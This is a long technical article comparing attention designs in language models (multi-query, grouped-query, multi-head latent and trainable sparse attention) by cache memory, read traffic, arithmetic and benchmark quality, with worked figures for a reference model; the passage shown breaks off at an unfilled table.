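The AlphaCode and Falcon teams also matched the number of sets to the number of chips they split a model across. Zadouri and colleagues give the general rule that, to avoid copies, a layer needs at least as many sets as there are chips. On fewer chips, GQA-8 again needs more memory per chip than MQA. If two chips share the reference model, each stores 194,560 bytes per token with GQA-8 and 48,640 with MQA.

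### What GQA gave back

The formula for stored bytes per token gives these results for the reference model:

| Design | Sets of keys and values per layer | Stored bytes per token | Saving over multi-head | Cache at 100,000 tokens | Time to fetch it on one Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 64 | 3,112,960 | 1 | 311 GB | 16 ms |
| GQA-8 | 8 | 389,120 | 8-fold | 38.9 GB | 2.0 ms |
| MQA | 1 | 48,640 | 64-fold | 4.9 GB | 0.25 ms |

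The attention compute is the same in all three cases.

GQA-8 came after MQA but stores eight times as much, in order to recover quality. Its cache is still one-eighth the size of multi-head attention's, at nearly the same quality. MQA already had the smallest cache available when GQA-8 appeared, so adding GQA's saving to MQA's would count the same bytes twice.

On memory alone, GQA was not obviously a better choice than MQA. Llama-3-70B, which uses GQA-8, has 140 gigabytes of weights and stores 327,680 bytes per token. With MQA it would store 40,960. Athiwaratkun and colleagues found that a model had to grow by 10% to make up for the quality lost in going from multi-head attention to MQA. If Llama-3-70B had to grow as much for the smaller step from GQA-8 to MQA, its weights would take up another 14 gigabytes. The smaller cache would make up for that once the conversations on the machine added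 up to about 49,000 tokens, which a single long document can reach. But a larger model also takes more compute to train and longer to read a prompt, MQA can make training unstable, and splitting the model across GPUs by heads cancels MQA's saving. These drawbacks probably explain GQA's popularity better than memory use does.

### GQA in the models of 2026

The proportion of memory that GQA saves varies between models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists eight sets of keys and values per layer for all three model sizes, which have 32, 64 and 128 query heads. The saving over multi-head attention is thus 4-fold at 8 billion parameters, 8-fold at 70 billion and 16-fold at 405 billion. The largest model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its cache is only four times as large. Google increased the number of sets in its smallest Gemma model from one per layer in the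 first generation to four in the second.

The 2026 survey *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* calls GQA "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models. The LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* classifies 138 models, from GPT-2 to releases of late 2026. Of these, 96 use GQA or a close relative, such as MQA. That group includes Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. Another 36 models use multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed vector, and only four use multi-head attention.

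Many of these models combine GQA with other savings, such as layers that attend only to recent tokens. Of the open models from early 2026 that Sebastian Raschka reviewed, only a few, including MiniMax M2.5 and Nanbeige 4.1, used GQA alone. Raschka thinks GQA remains attractive because it is robust and simple to implement, and because it needs little tuning during training.

Researchers are also still trying to improve the trade-off between memory and quality within GQA. Zadouri and colleagues let the key and the value share numbers as well. Each group stores one vector that serves as the whole value and half of the key. All heads share the other half of the key, which encodes the token's position. This roughly halves the cache. In a model with 1.47 billion parameters, the method had a perplexity of 10.12, compared with 10.20 for ordinary GQA.

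*Virtual Head Attention* (2026) addresses the problem that larger groups make the heads more alike. Its method adds two linear steps around attention during training, then merges them into the GQA matrices, so the finished model runs as standard GQA.

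## Did storing a compressed vector end the trade between memory and quality?

In May 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2, a language model with a new attention design called multi-head latent attention (MLA). Each layer stores one short compressed vector per token and derives the keys and values of all heads from it. Every head has its own keys and values, unlike in MQA and GQA, but the cache is smaller than with GQA-8. In most tests MLA has matched or beaten multi-head attention. Its results against GQA are closer, and it needs more arithmetic and is harder to split across chips.

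DeepSeek-V2 first drew attention for its price. Su Jianlin (2024) writes in *The Ultimate Tug-of-War between Cache and Performance* that DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens, about a hundredth of what competitors generally charged, and that DeepSeek named MLA as one of the main reasons for the low price.

### One short vector for all heads

In a model with 64 heads and a head dimension of 128, MLA handles the content of a token as follows:

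1. The layer multiplies the token's vector by a "down-projection" matrix. The result is a latent vector of 512 numbers, which goes into the cache.
2. Each head has its own "up-projection" matrix for keys, which turns the 512 numbers into a key of 128 numbers. A second matrix turns the same 512 numbers into the head's value.
3. Each head compares its query with its keys and averages its values, as in multi-head attention.

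The keys and values of all 64 heads come to 16,384 numbers, 32 times as many as the latent vector. The model learns the down-projection along with its other weights, so it can learn which information to keep. Zadouri and colleagues cite evidence that keys in ordinary models are highly redundant, with a few directions accounting for nearly all their variation.

### Folding the matrices together

Done literally, these steps would be very slow in decode. For every new token, the chip would have to rebuild the keys and values of every head for every earlier token. A rearrangement avoids this. Let c be the latent vector of a cached token, q a head's query, and U and V the head's up-projections for keys and values. Then

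score = q · (U c) = (Uᵀ q) · c

output = Σ wⱼ (V cⱼ) = V (Σ wⱼ cⱼ)

In the first line, the layer multiplies the query by Uᵀ once and then compares the result directly with the latent vectors. In the second line, it averages the latent vectors and then multiplies the result by V once.

A small example shows that the score can be computed from the latent vector without rebuilding the key. An up-projection U turns the latent vector c = (3, 1) into the key (4, 2, 6) by adding the two numbers, subtracting the second from the first, and doubling the first. With the query q = (1, 2, 1), the score is 4 + 4 + 6 = 14. Multiplying the query by Uᵀ instead gives (5, −1), and the dot product of that with c is also 15 − 1 = 14.

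*Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces this procedure through DeepSeek's code. The middle step, where the heads read the cache, is the same as in MQA, with one very long shared vector that serves as both key and value. In *Nine attention variants, one Pareto plot*, the blogger efficientagent measured a 30-fold speedup in MLA from the rearrangement at 128,000 tokens.

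### Sixty-four numbers for position

The rearrangement conflicts with rotary position encoding, which most current models use to represent where tokens are. This method rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens. The rotation comes between q and U and differs for every distance, so the layer would need a different folded query for each cached token.

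DeepSeek therefore keeps position out of the compressed vector. The layer computes a second key of 64 numbers directly from the token's vector, rotates it and stores it next to the compressed vector. All heads share this key, and each head extends its query by 64 numbers to match. The score is the sum of the content score and the position score, divided by √192 because each full query now has 128 + 64 numbers.

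### How much it saves

MLA thus stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token and layer. At a head dimension of 128, GQA-8 stores 2,048 and MQA 256, so in memory MLA is equivalent to GQA with two and a quarter sets of keys and values. For the reference model:

| Design | Numbers per token and layer | Stored bytes per token | Cache at 100,000 tokens | Operations per new token at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
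| Multi-head | 16,384 | 3,112,960 | 311 GB | 0.31 trillion |
| GQA-8 | 2,048 | 389,120 | 38.9 GB | 0.31 trillion |
| MLA | 576 | 109,440 | 10.9 GB | 1.3 trillion |
| MQA | 256 | 48,640 | 4.9 GB | 0.31 trillion |

MLA shrinks the cache 28-fold compared with multi-head attention, but only 3.6-fold compared with GQA-8, which was already in wide use. MQA, which dates from 2019, needs less than half as much cache as MLA.

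The memory saving over multi-head attention depends on the number of heads, because the latent vector has the same length however many heads use it. DeepSeek-V3, the successor to DeepSeek-V2, has 128 heads. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* gives a 57-fold saving for that model.

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so it stores 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, lists figures for two models that use GQA. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, stores 327,680 bytes per token, and Meta's Llama-3.1 405B stores 516,096. That is 4.7 and 7.3 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. MLA accounts for a factor of 3.6 in each case, because both models store 4,096 bytes per token in each layer and DeepSeek-V3 stores 1,152. The rest of the difference comes from DeepSeek-V3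 having fewer layers than Qwen, which has 80, and Llama, which has 126.

Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, switched from GQA to MLA between two generations of its models. According to Lockwood's *glm 5*, GLM-4.5 has 92 main layers with eight sets of keys and values each, and GLM-5 has 78 main layers with a 512-number latent vector each. With the usual 64 numbers for position added to each vector, the attention cache drops from 377 to 90 kilobytes per token, even though the model grew from 355 to 744 billion parameters.

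### Is the quality really as good?

According to the notes in *DeepSeek V2*, DeepSeek claimed that MLA performs better than multi-head attention. Raschka reports that in the experiments behind this claim, GQA did worse than multi-head attention, while MLA did about as well or slightly better. But Meng, Yao and Zhang (2025) object in *TransMLA* that DeepSeek published no experiment comparing MLA with GQA. Both descriptions can be right if DeepSeek compared each design only with multi-head attention. In that case, the experiments would not settle whether a developer already using GQA should switch to MLA.

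Meng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect good quality from MLA. In GQA-8, the 64 heads use only eight different keys, 1,024 numbers in total. A latent vector could hold these numbers, with up-projections that copy each key to its eight heads. So MLA can reproduce any GQA layer with the same cache size. It can also represent layers that GQA cannot, because each head can combine the stored numbers in its own way. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) similarly attributes the lower quality of GQA and MQA to the parameters they remove.

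The proof leaves out position encoding, and it compares caches of equal size. DeepSeek's latent vector is a quarter the size of GQA-8's cache, so the proof shows only that it can match GQA with two sets of keys and values. Training also doesn't always find the best function a design can represent. Meng and colleagues converted Qwen2.5 models to MLA without changing the size of the cache, then trained the keys and values of both versions further. The MLA versions did better, particularly in mathematics and code. But the extra capacity made little difference by itself. When they added it with a simpler starting point for the new matrices, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose only from 81.96% to 82.11%.

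Tests that train every design from scratch are more informative. Zadouri and colleagues ran such tests at four model sizes and Liu and colleagues at one, and both kept the total number of parameters about equal across designs. The table shows average perplexity, where lower is better. The two teams used different texts, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Parameters | Multi-head | GQA | MLA |
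|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zadouri and colleagues | 183 million | 41.83 | 42.52 | 40.29 |
| Zadouri and colleagues | 433 million | 29.99 | 30.14 | 28.23 |
| Zadouri and colleagues | 876 million | 25.84 | 25.29 | 24.93 |
| Zadouri and colleagues | 1.47 billion | 21.21 | 21.07 | 21.20 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2.9 billion | 13.86 | 14.14 | 13.73 |

MLA matched or beat multi-head attention every time, which supports DeepSeek's claim. It lost its lead over GQA at 1.47 billion parameters, where the GQA model had four sets of keys and values and a cache 1.8 times as large as MLA's. At that size, MLA averaged 59.1% on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 60.2% for GQA and 60.1% for multi-head attention. In Liu and colleagues' larger model, MLA led GQA again, by 58.7% to 57.9%.

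Small design decisions changed the results by similar amounts. At 876 million parameters, Zadouri and colleagues lengthened the position key from 32 to 48 numbers, and MLA's average score rose from 56.7% to 57.8%. GQA scored 56.9%, so this setting determined which design scored higher. When Liu and colleagues added a gate, a learned step that scales the attention output, to both designs, MLA's advantage over GQA in perplexity shrank from 3% to 1.2%.

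Raschka has heard from colleagues that GQA works better than MLA below about 100 billion parameters, or is at least easier to get right. The Indian company Sarvam's models fit this pattern, with GQA in the 30-billion-parameter model and MLA in the 105-billion-parameter one. The controlled tests don't show such a threshold, since MLA did well in several very small models. GQA did win at every cache size in efficientagent's test, but that test used only 30 million parameters. The difficulty of tuning MLA seems to explain the colleagues' experience better than model size does.

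While developing GLM-5, Zhipu found that MLA could not match GQA-8 when the model was trained with Muon, a method that evens out the updates to each weight matrix (*GLM-5*, 2026). The team then evened out the updates for each head's part of the matrices separately, a change it calls Muon Split.

| Design | RACE (reading) | BBH (reasoning) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
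| GQA-8 | 79.6 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 38.5 |
| MLA | 77.8 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 33.5 |
| MLA with Muon Split | 79.9 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 36.7 |

*GLM-5* concludes that MLA now matches GQA-8, which is generous because MLA still scores 1.5 to 2.6 points lower on three of the four tests. Zhipu used MLA anyway, and a 3.6-fold memory saving may well be worth a point or two. But that is still a trade between memory and quality, though a better one than before.

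### Converting finished models

Developers with a good GQA model may not want to train a new one, so several groups have worked on converting GQA models to MLA. The main obstacle is position encoding. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* explains that a GQA model without position encoding has an exact MLA equivalent. For models with it, a later version of TransMLA mixes the key heads so that the first few hold the most important position information, then drops the rotation that encodes position from the others, which makes the conversion approximate.

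*CARE* (2026) addresses a different source of error, which is that a compressed matrix close to the original can still give quite different results. It therefore chooses the compressed matrices to preserve what each layer computes on real text. It also gives longer latent vectors to the layers that are harder to compress.

### Four times the arithmetic

During decoding, each head compares its folded query with all 576 stored numbers and averages 512 of them. This takes 2 × 576 + 2 × 512 = 2,176 operations per cached token, compared with 4 × 128 = 512 for a head in multi-head attention or GQA. McCormick (2025) also puts the increase at about fourfold and considers the extra computation worthwhile because it reduces memory reads.

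On a Rubin GPU, at 100,000 tokens, the reference model takes 0.57 milliseconds to fetch the cache and 0.33 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so attention takes about 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 2.0 milliseconds for GQA-8.

More heads do more arithmetic for each byte fetched, which leaves less margin before arithmetic becomes the limit. DeepSeek-V3's 128 heads do about 242 operations per byte. That suits the H100, an older NVIDIA chip, which can do 295 in the time it takes to fetch a byte. A Rubin GPU can do only 208, so arithmetic would be the limit there, and storing the same numbers in fewer bits would save memory but no time unless the arithmetic got faster too. *GLM-5* makes the same criticism, that DeepSeek chose its number of heads for one particular chip. To fix this, Zhipu cut the number of heads by a third and lengthened each head's query and key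 from 192 to 256 numbers. This reduces decode arithmetic by about a third, with roughly the same scores as MLA with Muon Split.

The limit also matters for speculative decoding, which DeepSeek-V3 uses. A model drafts several tokens with little compute, then checks them in one step. Normally the check adds little time, because the chip fetches the cache once for all the drafted tokens. With MLA, the arithmetic units are already heavily used, so they have less spare capacity for the check. Zadouri and colleagues measured MLA at 610 trillion operations per second on an H100 with just one token per step, out of a theoretical maximum of 989 trillion.

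Getting close to these speeds takes specially written GPU programs. DeepSeek published its own, FlashMLA, in 2025. MLA brings no comparable benefit in prefill, because the layer computes the full keys and values and works like multi-head attention.

### A vector that is hard to split

When engineers split a model across chips by heads, MLA has the same problem as MQA. Every head needs the whole latent vector, so each chip has to hold a copy. The table below shows the kilobytes per cached token on each chip for the reference model, calculated with Liu and colleagues' formulas. The last two rows are newer designs intended to solve this problem.

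| Design | 1 chip | 2 chips | 4 chips | 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-8 | 389 | 195 | 97 | 49 |
| MLA | 109 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| GLA-2 | 109 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| MLRA-4 | 109 | 61 | 36 | 36 |

With four chips, MLA no longer saves memory over GQA-8, and with eight, GQA-8 needs less than half as much memory per chip as MLA. Operators can avoid copying MLA's cache to every chip by splitting the work by conversation, as Google did with MQA. But then each chip needs all the attention weights, and chips with short conversations sit idle while others finish long ones.

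Grouped latent attention (GLA), from Zadouri and colleagues, divides the latent vector in two. Half the heads use the first 256 numbers and the other half use the second 256, so two chips can each store one half of the vector. A GLA model with 1.47 billion parameters had a perplexity of 21.16, slightly better than MLA's.

They also tested a version with eight latent vectors on eight H100s, using a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. With 64 requests at once, it produced up to twice as many tokens per second as MLA. When prompts varied in length up to 131,000 tokens, it produced about 2.5 times as many as MLA with the work split partly by conversation. However, its eight vectors of 256 numbers add up to 2,048 numbers, as many as in GQA-8, so it loses MLA's saving in total storage.

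Liu and colleagues' own design, multi-head low-rank attention (MLRA), keeps the total at 576 numbers. It cuts the latent vector into four blocks of 128 numbers, runs attention on each block separately and adds up the four outputs. Each chip then needs only one block and the 64 numbers for position. In a test with a single long conversation, MLRA was 2.8 times as fast as MLA and 1.05 to 1.26 times as fast as GQA, so GQA was also more than twice as fast as MLA. MLRA's perplexity was 13.67, compared with 13.73 for MLA.

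*GQLA* (2026) lets the operator run the same model with either the compact latent vector or ordinary grouped keys and values, which take more memory but are easy to split. This works because groups of heads share up-projections. Converting DeepSeek-V3.1 to this design changed its average over eight tasks by at most 0.05 percentage points, although its perplexity rose. Models that originally used GQA lost more.

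### Few attempts to go below 576

GLA-2 and MLRA-4 store as much per token as MLA but divide it better. Among the designs that Liu and colleagues compared, only MQA and one called MFA store less. MFA stores 512 numbers per token, split between one long key and one long value that all heads share. Its perplexity was 14.32, about the same as MQA's 14.31, even though MQA's cache is half the size. MLA stores only slightly more than MFA and did much better, so using the same numbers for both key and value may be an important part of why MLA works.

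TPA, which builds the keys and values of all heads from two shared ones, would store 768 numbers in the reference model. Its perplexity was 13.99, between those of multi-head attention and GQA.

Another latent design, from *GTA* (2025), performed about as well as GQA in a 1-billion-parameter model while using 30% of the cache and 37.5% of the attention compute. It needs less compute partly because several heads share the same attention weights. Its cache is 3.3 times smaller than GQA's, close to the 3.6-fold reduction that MLA had achieved over GQA-8 a year earlier.

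## What does sparse attention save if the whole cache is still stored?

Sparse attention reads fewer cache entries, whereas MQA, GQA and MLA shrink each entry. For each new token, the model selects a small part of the context, often around 2,000 tokens. The selection changes with every token, so the model has to keep all the entries in case a later token needs them. Sparse attention therefore reduces read traffic and attention compute but frees no memory. The main designs of 2025 need slightly more memory, because they also store data for selecting entries.

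Earlier methods made attention sparse by adding a selection rule after training. In trainable sparse attention, the model learns during training which tokens to read.

### Three branches in Native Sparse Attention

In February 2025 a team from DeepSeek and several universities introduced Native Sparse Attention, or NSA (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, *Native Sparse Attention*, 2025). Each layer runs three attention branches for every query:

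1. Compressed. A small learned network turns each stretch of 32 tokens into one key and one value. A new stretch starts every 16 tokens, so the stretches overlap. The query attends to all these summaries, which gives it a rough view of the whole text.
2. Selected. The layer divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens and reads 16 of them in full. It always reads the opening block and the two nearest ones, and picks the other 13 by score.
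3. Sliding window. The query attends to the latest 512 tokens.

A learned gate sets how much each branch contributes to the output. The block scores take very little extra computation because they come from attention weights the compressed branch has already computed. If the text mentioned Anna's letter 50,000 tokens ago, the summary of that passage could get a high weight, and the layer would then read the passage itself.

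NSA selects blocks rather than single tokens because GPUs fetch neighboring data much faster than scattered data. It also requires all the heads that share a set of keys and values to select the same blocks. If 16 heads in a GQA group selected blocks separately, the GPU would have to fetch every block that any of them selected, losing much of the saving.

### Why the model trains with sparsity from the start

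A model trained with full attention spreads its attention widely. Yuan and colleagues cite a finding that the top 20% of attention covers only 70% of the total attention scores. If developers make such a model sparse afterwards, they may cut off heads it relies on to retrieve facts. Training with sparse attention lets the rest of the model adapt, and it also takes less compute on long texts.

A selection rule is hard to train, however. Models learn through small adjustments to their weights, but a small change in a block's score usually doesn't change which blocks are in the top 16, so the training signal can't pass through the selection. NSA avoids this problem because the compressed branch contributes directly to the output and learns in the ordinary way.

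The main test compared NSA with full attention in a 27-billion-parameter model that uses GQA and activates 3 billion parameters per token. Both versions trained on about 270 billion tokens in 8,000-token pieces, then on longer texts. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Full attention | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and code | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| LongBench (questions about long texts) | 43.7 | 46.9 |
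| AIME mathematics, answers of up to 8,192 tokens | 4.6 | 12.1 |
| AIME mathematics, answers of up to 16,384 tokens | 9.2 | 14.6 |

NSA also found a planted sentence at every position in texts of 64,000 tokens. Its lead on ordinary tests is small enough that another training run might reverse it, but there is no sign of a loss in quality.

The LongBench test also included methods that make a finished model sparse, with about the same number of tokens read per query. One of them computes all the attention scores and keeps only the highest, which saves little work but shows how well selection could do without retraining. It scored 42.3, a little below full attention. Practical methods, which estimate the scores, reached 30.3 to 39.2. Most of their loss therefore came from picking the wrong tokens. NSA's advantage over the near-ideal selection supports training models with sparse attention.

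With 64,000 tokens on A100 chips, NSA's attention ran 9.0 times as fast as full attention in the forward pass, which computes the output, and 6.0 times as fast in the backward pass, which computes the adjustments to the weights. Yuan and colleagues expect decoding to be 11.6 times as fast, but they calculated that figure from memory traffic and did not time it. At 65,536 tokens, a query reads 5,632 entries (4,096 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones), while full attention reads all 65,536.

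Nearly three quarters of those reads are summaries, and their number grows with the length of the text. With one summary for every 16 tokens, traffic can never fall by more than a factor of 16, however long the context. The layer still stores a full set of keys and values, because the selected branch may need any block, and the summaries make the cache about 6% larger.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published a similar design called MoBA (Mixture of Block Attention) in the same month. MoBA summarizes each block by averaging its keys, without a separate network, and compares the query with that average. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* that MoBA uses very large blocks and trains its selection only through the model's ordinary objective of predicting the next token. Averaging is simple, but it can hide one important token among many irrelevant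 ones. In *DashAttention*, Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) consider it less expressive than a learned summary.

### DeepSeek's indexer

DeepSeek released its next large model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, in September 2025. Instead of NSA, it uses a simpler design called DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which selects single tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DSA in full.

DSA adds an indexer to each layer. The indexer stores one short key per token, separate from the main cache. For each new token it computes several short queries and gives every earlier token s a score:

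score of token s = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)

Here kₛ is the indexer's key for token s, qⱼ is the query of indexer head j, and wⱼ is a weight that depends on the new token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the queries of two heads have dot products of 3 and −2 with a token's key, and the heads have weights of 0.5 and 1, the token's score is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 1.5. The layer then picks the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs its main attention only on those.

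The main attention is MLA. All heads read the same latent vector for each token, so they also share one selection of tokens. The indexer still has to scan the whole context for every new token, but each comparison takes little work. The indexer's keys have 128 numbers each in an 8-bit format, while MLA stores 576 numbers per token, usually in 16 bits.

### Converting a finished model

DeepSeek did not train V3.2 from scratch. It converted an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, in two stages:

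1. Warm-up. The model keeps full attention, and all its weights stay fixed except the indexer's. The indexer learns to predict the main attention weights, added up over all heads. This stage took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.
2. Sparse training. The main attention now reads only the 2,048 selected tokens, and the whole model adapts. The indexer continues to learn from the main attention weights, and the rest of the model learns to predict the next token. This stage took 15,000 steps and 943.7 billion tokens.

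The conversion weakens the argument that a model has to be trained with sparse attention from the start, although it took 944 billion tokens, over three times as many as were used in the NSA test model's main training.

DSA also trains a separate selector to imitate attention weights, a method that had given worse results than NSA a few months earlier. Yuan and colleagues had tried it in a 3-billion-parameter model, which predicted text less well than the same model with NSA. One difference is that their selector represented each block by a single key, whereas DSA scores every token. The warm-up may matter too, because it gives the indexer time to learn before the model depends on it.

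*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports no substantial loss of quality against V3.1-Terminus on short or long texts. Users who compared answers on the website Chatbot Arena rated the two models about equally, and the sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the sparse model had 944 billion tokens of additional training, which could have hidden a small loss. However, both models went through the same kind of training afterwards, and outsiders ran the long-context tests using questions the developers had not seen.

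The indexer misses some of what the model would otherwise read. In *LatentIndex*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked at the 2,048 tokens that each head would weight most under full attention. DeepSeek's indexer captured 99.3% of that weight at a context length of 4,000 tokens, but 90.0% at 128,000. Part of the loss is unavoidable because 128 heads that weight tokens differently have to share one list. The model's score on RULER, a set of retrieval tests, fell from 97.2 to 94.3 over the same range, though models with full attention usually get worse on longer texts too.

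A fixed limit of 2,048 tokens may also suit some queries better than others. Huang and colleagues criticize fixed limits for this reason, and their design lets the number of blocks vary with the query. It matched the accuracy of full attention while skipping 75% of the context, a much smaller share than DSA skips in long texts.

### The price cut

DeepSeek lowered its prices by more than half on the day it released V3.2-Exp. The Decoder lists the changes, in dollars per million tokens:

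| | Old price | New price | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input the service has already processed and stored | 0.07 | 0.028 | 60% |
| New input | 0.56 | 0.28 | 50% |
| Output | 1.68 | 0.42 | 75% |

The price of output fell most, as one would expect if decoding took less work. But prices are a poor measure of what DSA saves. Customers pay the same rate for short and long requests, and with fewer than 2,048 tokens of context the model reads all of them anyway, so the indexer only adds work. DeepSeek may also have accepted a lower margin or cut costs elsewhere in its service.

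### An example at 128,000 tokens

The effect on each cost is easier to see in the reference model, with its 95 layers and 64 heads. Suppose it uses MLA and adds DeepSeek's indexer, which has 64 heads of its own. According to Wang and colleagues, each indexer key takes 132 bytes per layer. At 128,000 tokens:

| | MLA, full attention | MLA with DSA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored: main cache | 14.0 GB | 14.0 GB | none |
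| Stored: indexer keys | none | 1.6 GB | |
| Stored: total | 14.0 GB | 15.6 GB | 11% more |
| Read per new token: main cache | 14.0 GB | 0.22 GB | 62.5-fold less |
| Read per new token: indexer keys | none | 1.6 GB | |
| Read per new token: total | 14.0 GB | 1.8 GB | 7.7-fold less |
| Operations per new token | 1.69 trillion | 0.23 trillion | 7.5-fold less |

The main attention reads 2,048 tokens instead of 128,000, so its traffic falls 62.5-fold. But the indexer has to read all its keys, which account for nearly nine tenths of the remaining traffic. On a Rubin GPU, the time to fetch the data falls from 0.73 milliseconds to about 0.10.

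A longer context hardly improves the saving in traffic, which approaches a limit of 8.7-fold because the main cache takes 109,440 bytes per token and the indexer keys take 12,540. Reading fewer than 2,048 tokens would also help little. Further savings in traffic would have to come mostly from the indexer, for example by shortening its keys or sharing them across several layers.

The saving in arithmetic depends on the number of heads. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 128 main heads, twice as many as the reference model, but the same number of indexer heads (64). Sparse attention cuts its attention compute at 128,000 tokens about 13-fold.

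DSA stores slightly more bytes per token than MLA, but it cuts read traffic by a factor of nearly eight.

### Moving the cache to cheaper memory

With long contexts, chips running models with sparse attention often run out of memory before computing power. *HiSparse* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on GLM-5.1, a Zhipu model that uses DSA. A request with 128,000 tokens takes up 13.09 gigabytes of memory, and one with a million tokens would take more than 100 of the 141 gigabytes on an NVIDIA H200. A server with eight H200s can hold about 60 requests with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output, but only about 15 with 128,000 tokens.

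Sparse attention can still reduce GPU memory use, because the GPU needs only the selected entries at each step. HiSparse keeps the complete cache in host memory (the server's CPU memory), which is usually larger than GPU memory. After a layer selects its entries, the GPU fetches the ones it lacks. The model still reads the same tokens, so moving the cache does not affect quality.

The connection between the two memories is slow, though. GLM-5.1 reads about 200 megabytes of entries per token it writes, and if each GPU had to fetch all of them from host memory, a dozen requests would saturate the connection. But the selections for consecutive tokens overlap a great deal. If the GPU keeps only the 2,048 entries selected for the previous token, it has to fetch 30% of the next selection. If it has room for 4,096 entries and discards the least recently used ones, it has to fetch 13%. Even with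 perfect knowledge of future selections, it would have to fetch 8%.

Xie and colleagues estimate that a 128,000-token request needs about 0.4 gigabytes of GPU memory, a 30-fold reduction. This seems too optimistic because it leaves out the indexer keys, which have to stay on the GPU. They describe these keys as tiny, at most a few hundred bytes per token, but that figure seems to be for one layer rather than all 78. If GLM-5.1 stores its indexer keys as DeepSeek-V3.2 does, they take about 10,000 bytes per token, or 1.35 gigabytes for the request. The reduction would then be closer to eightfold, about the same as the saving in traffic and for the same reason.

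Even so, Xie and colleagues measured large gains in throughput on working systems. GLM-5.1's peak output rose from 624 to 1,919 tokens per second with 32,000-token inputs, and from 232 to 680 with 160,000-token inputs. It did not rise with 4,000-token inputs, because the cache already fitted in GPU memory. A smaller Qwen model, made sparse without retraining, went from 111 to 520 tokens per second at 200,000 tokens.

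Individual users wait slightly longer for each token. In tests of the newer GLM-5.2 with few requests at a time, fetching entries from host memory added 7 to 8 milliseconds to the 25 that each token took. The model's layers share one selection in groups of four, so the system can fetch entries for the later layers in advance. This cut the added delay to about 3 milliseconds.

*SparDA* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for models whose layers select blocks separately. It trains each layer to predict which blocks the next layer will need, so that they can be transferred while the current layer is still computing. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 128,000 tokens of context, decoding was up to 1.7 times as fast as with a sparse model that fetches blocks only when it needs them.

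None of this reduces the total memory a conversation occupies. HiSparse filled about a terabyte of host memory with 256 requests at a time. Some newer servers lack such a reserve because their host memory is no larger than their GPU memory. Reducing total memory use requires smaller or fewer cache entries. DeepSeek-V4, for example, combines selection with token merging.

### MiniMax goes back to full attention

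The Chinese company MiniMax provided the best-known evidence against more efficient forms of attention. Most layers of its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, used linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary. MiniMax returned to full attention in every layer for M2, released in October 2025. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained why in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax (2025) also published as a company post.

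The main reason was a loss of quality that standard benchmarks missed. The mixed design had matched full attention on MMLU, LongBench and other such tests, but larger models with this design were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts from different places. MiniMax then built tests for this weakness and improved the design until it seemed to catch up. But without very large experiments, it could not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in larger models, or whether the design had other weaknesses.

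Software was another obstacle, because programs for full attention are mature, while those for linear and sparse attention were not. MiniMax lists three problems it would have had to solve for linear attention: sensitivity to low-precision numbers, reuse of stored prompts between requests, and speculative decoding.

MiniMax also tried sliding windows, in which some layers or heads attend only to recent tokens. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company trained many versions on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, and all of them got worse at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples in the prompt. MiniMax found that the heads that search the whole text develop early in pre-training, and that later training can hardly change them.

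This is serious evidence, because MiniMax had a strong incentive to find a more efficient design and spent heavily on the search. The warning about benchmarks also applies to NSA and DSA, since their developers rely largely on the same kinds of tests. But the designs that failed work differently from NSA and DSA. A sliding window hides distant tokens however important they are, and linear attention compresses them into a fixed amount of memory. In DSA, a head can still read any token in the text if the indexer selects it.

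### MiniMax adopts sparse attention

In June 2026 MiniMax published its own sparse design, MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA), which it uses in its M3 model. Lai and colleagues, including Sun, built MSA on GQA. An indexer scores every token, gives each block of 128 tokens the score of its highest-scoring token, and selects 16 blocks, again 2,048 tokens in total. Unlike in DSA, the selection is separate for each group of heads. As in DSA, the indexer learns to match the main attention weights. The selection always includes the block that contains the current token.

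They tested it in a model with 109 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens. One version used sparse attention from the start, except during a short warm-up for the indexer. Another was trained with full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens, then converted to sparse attention over the remaining 400 billion.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
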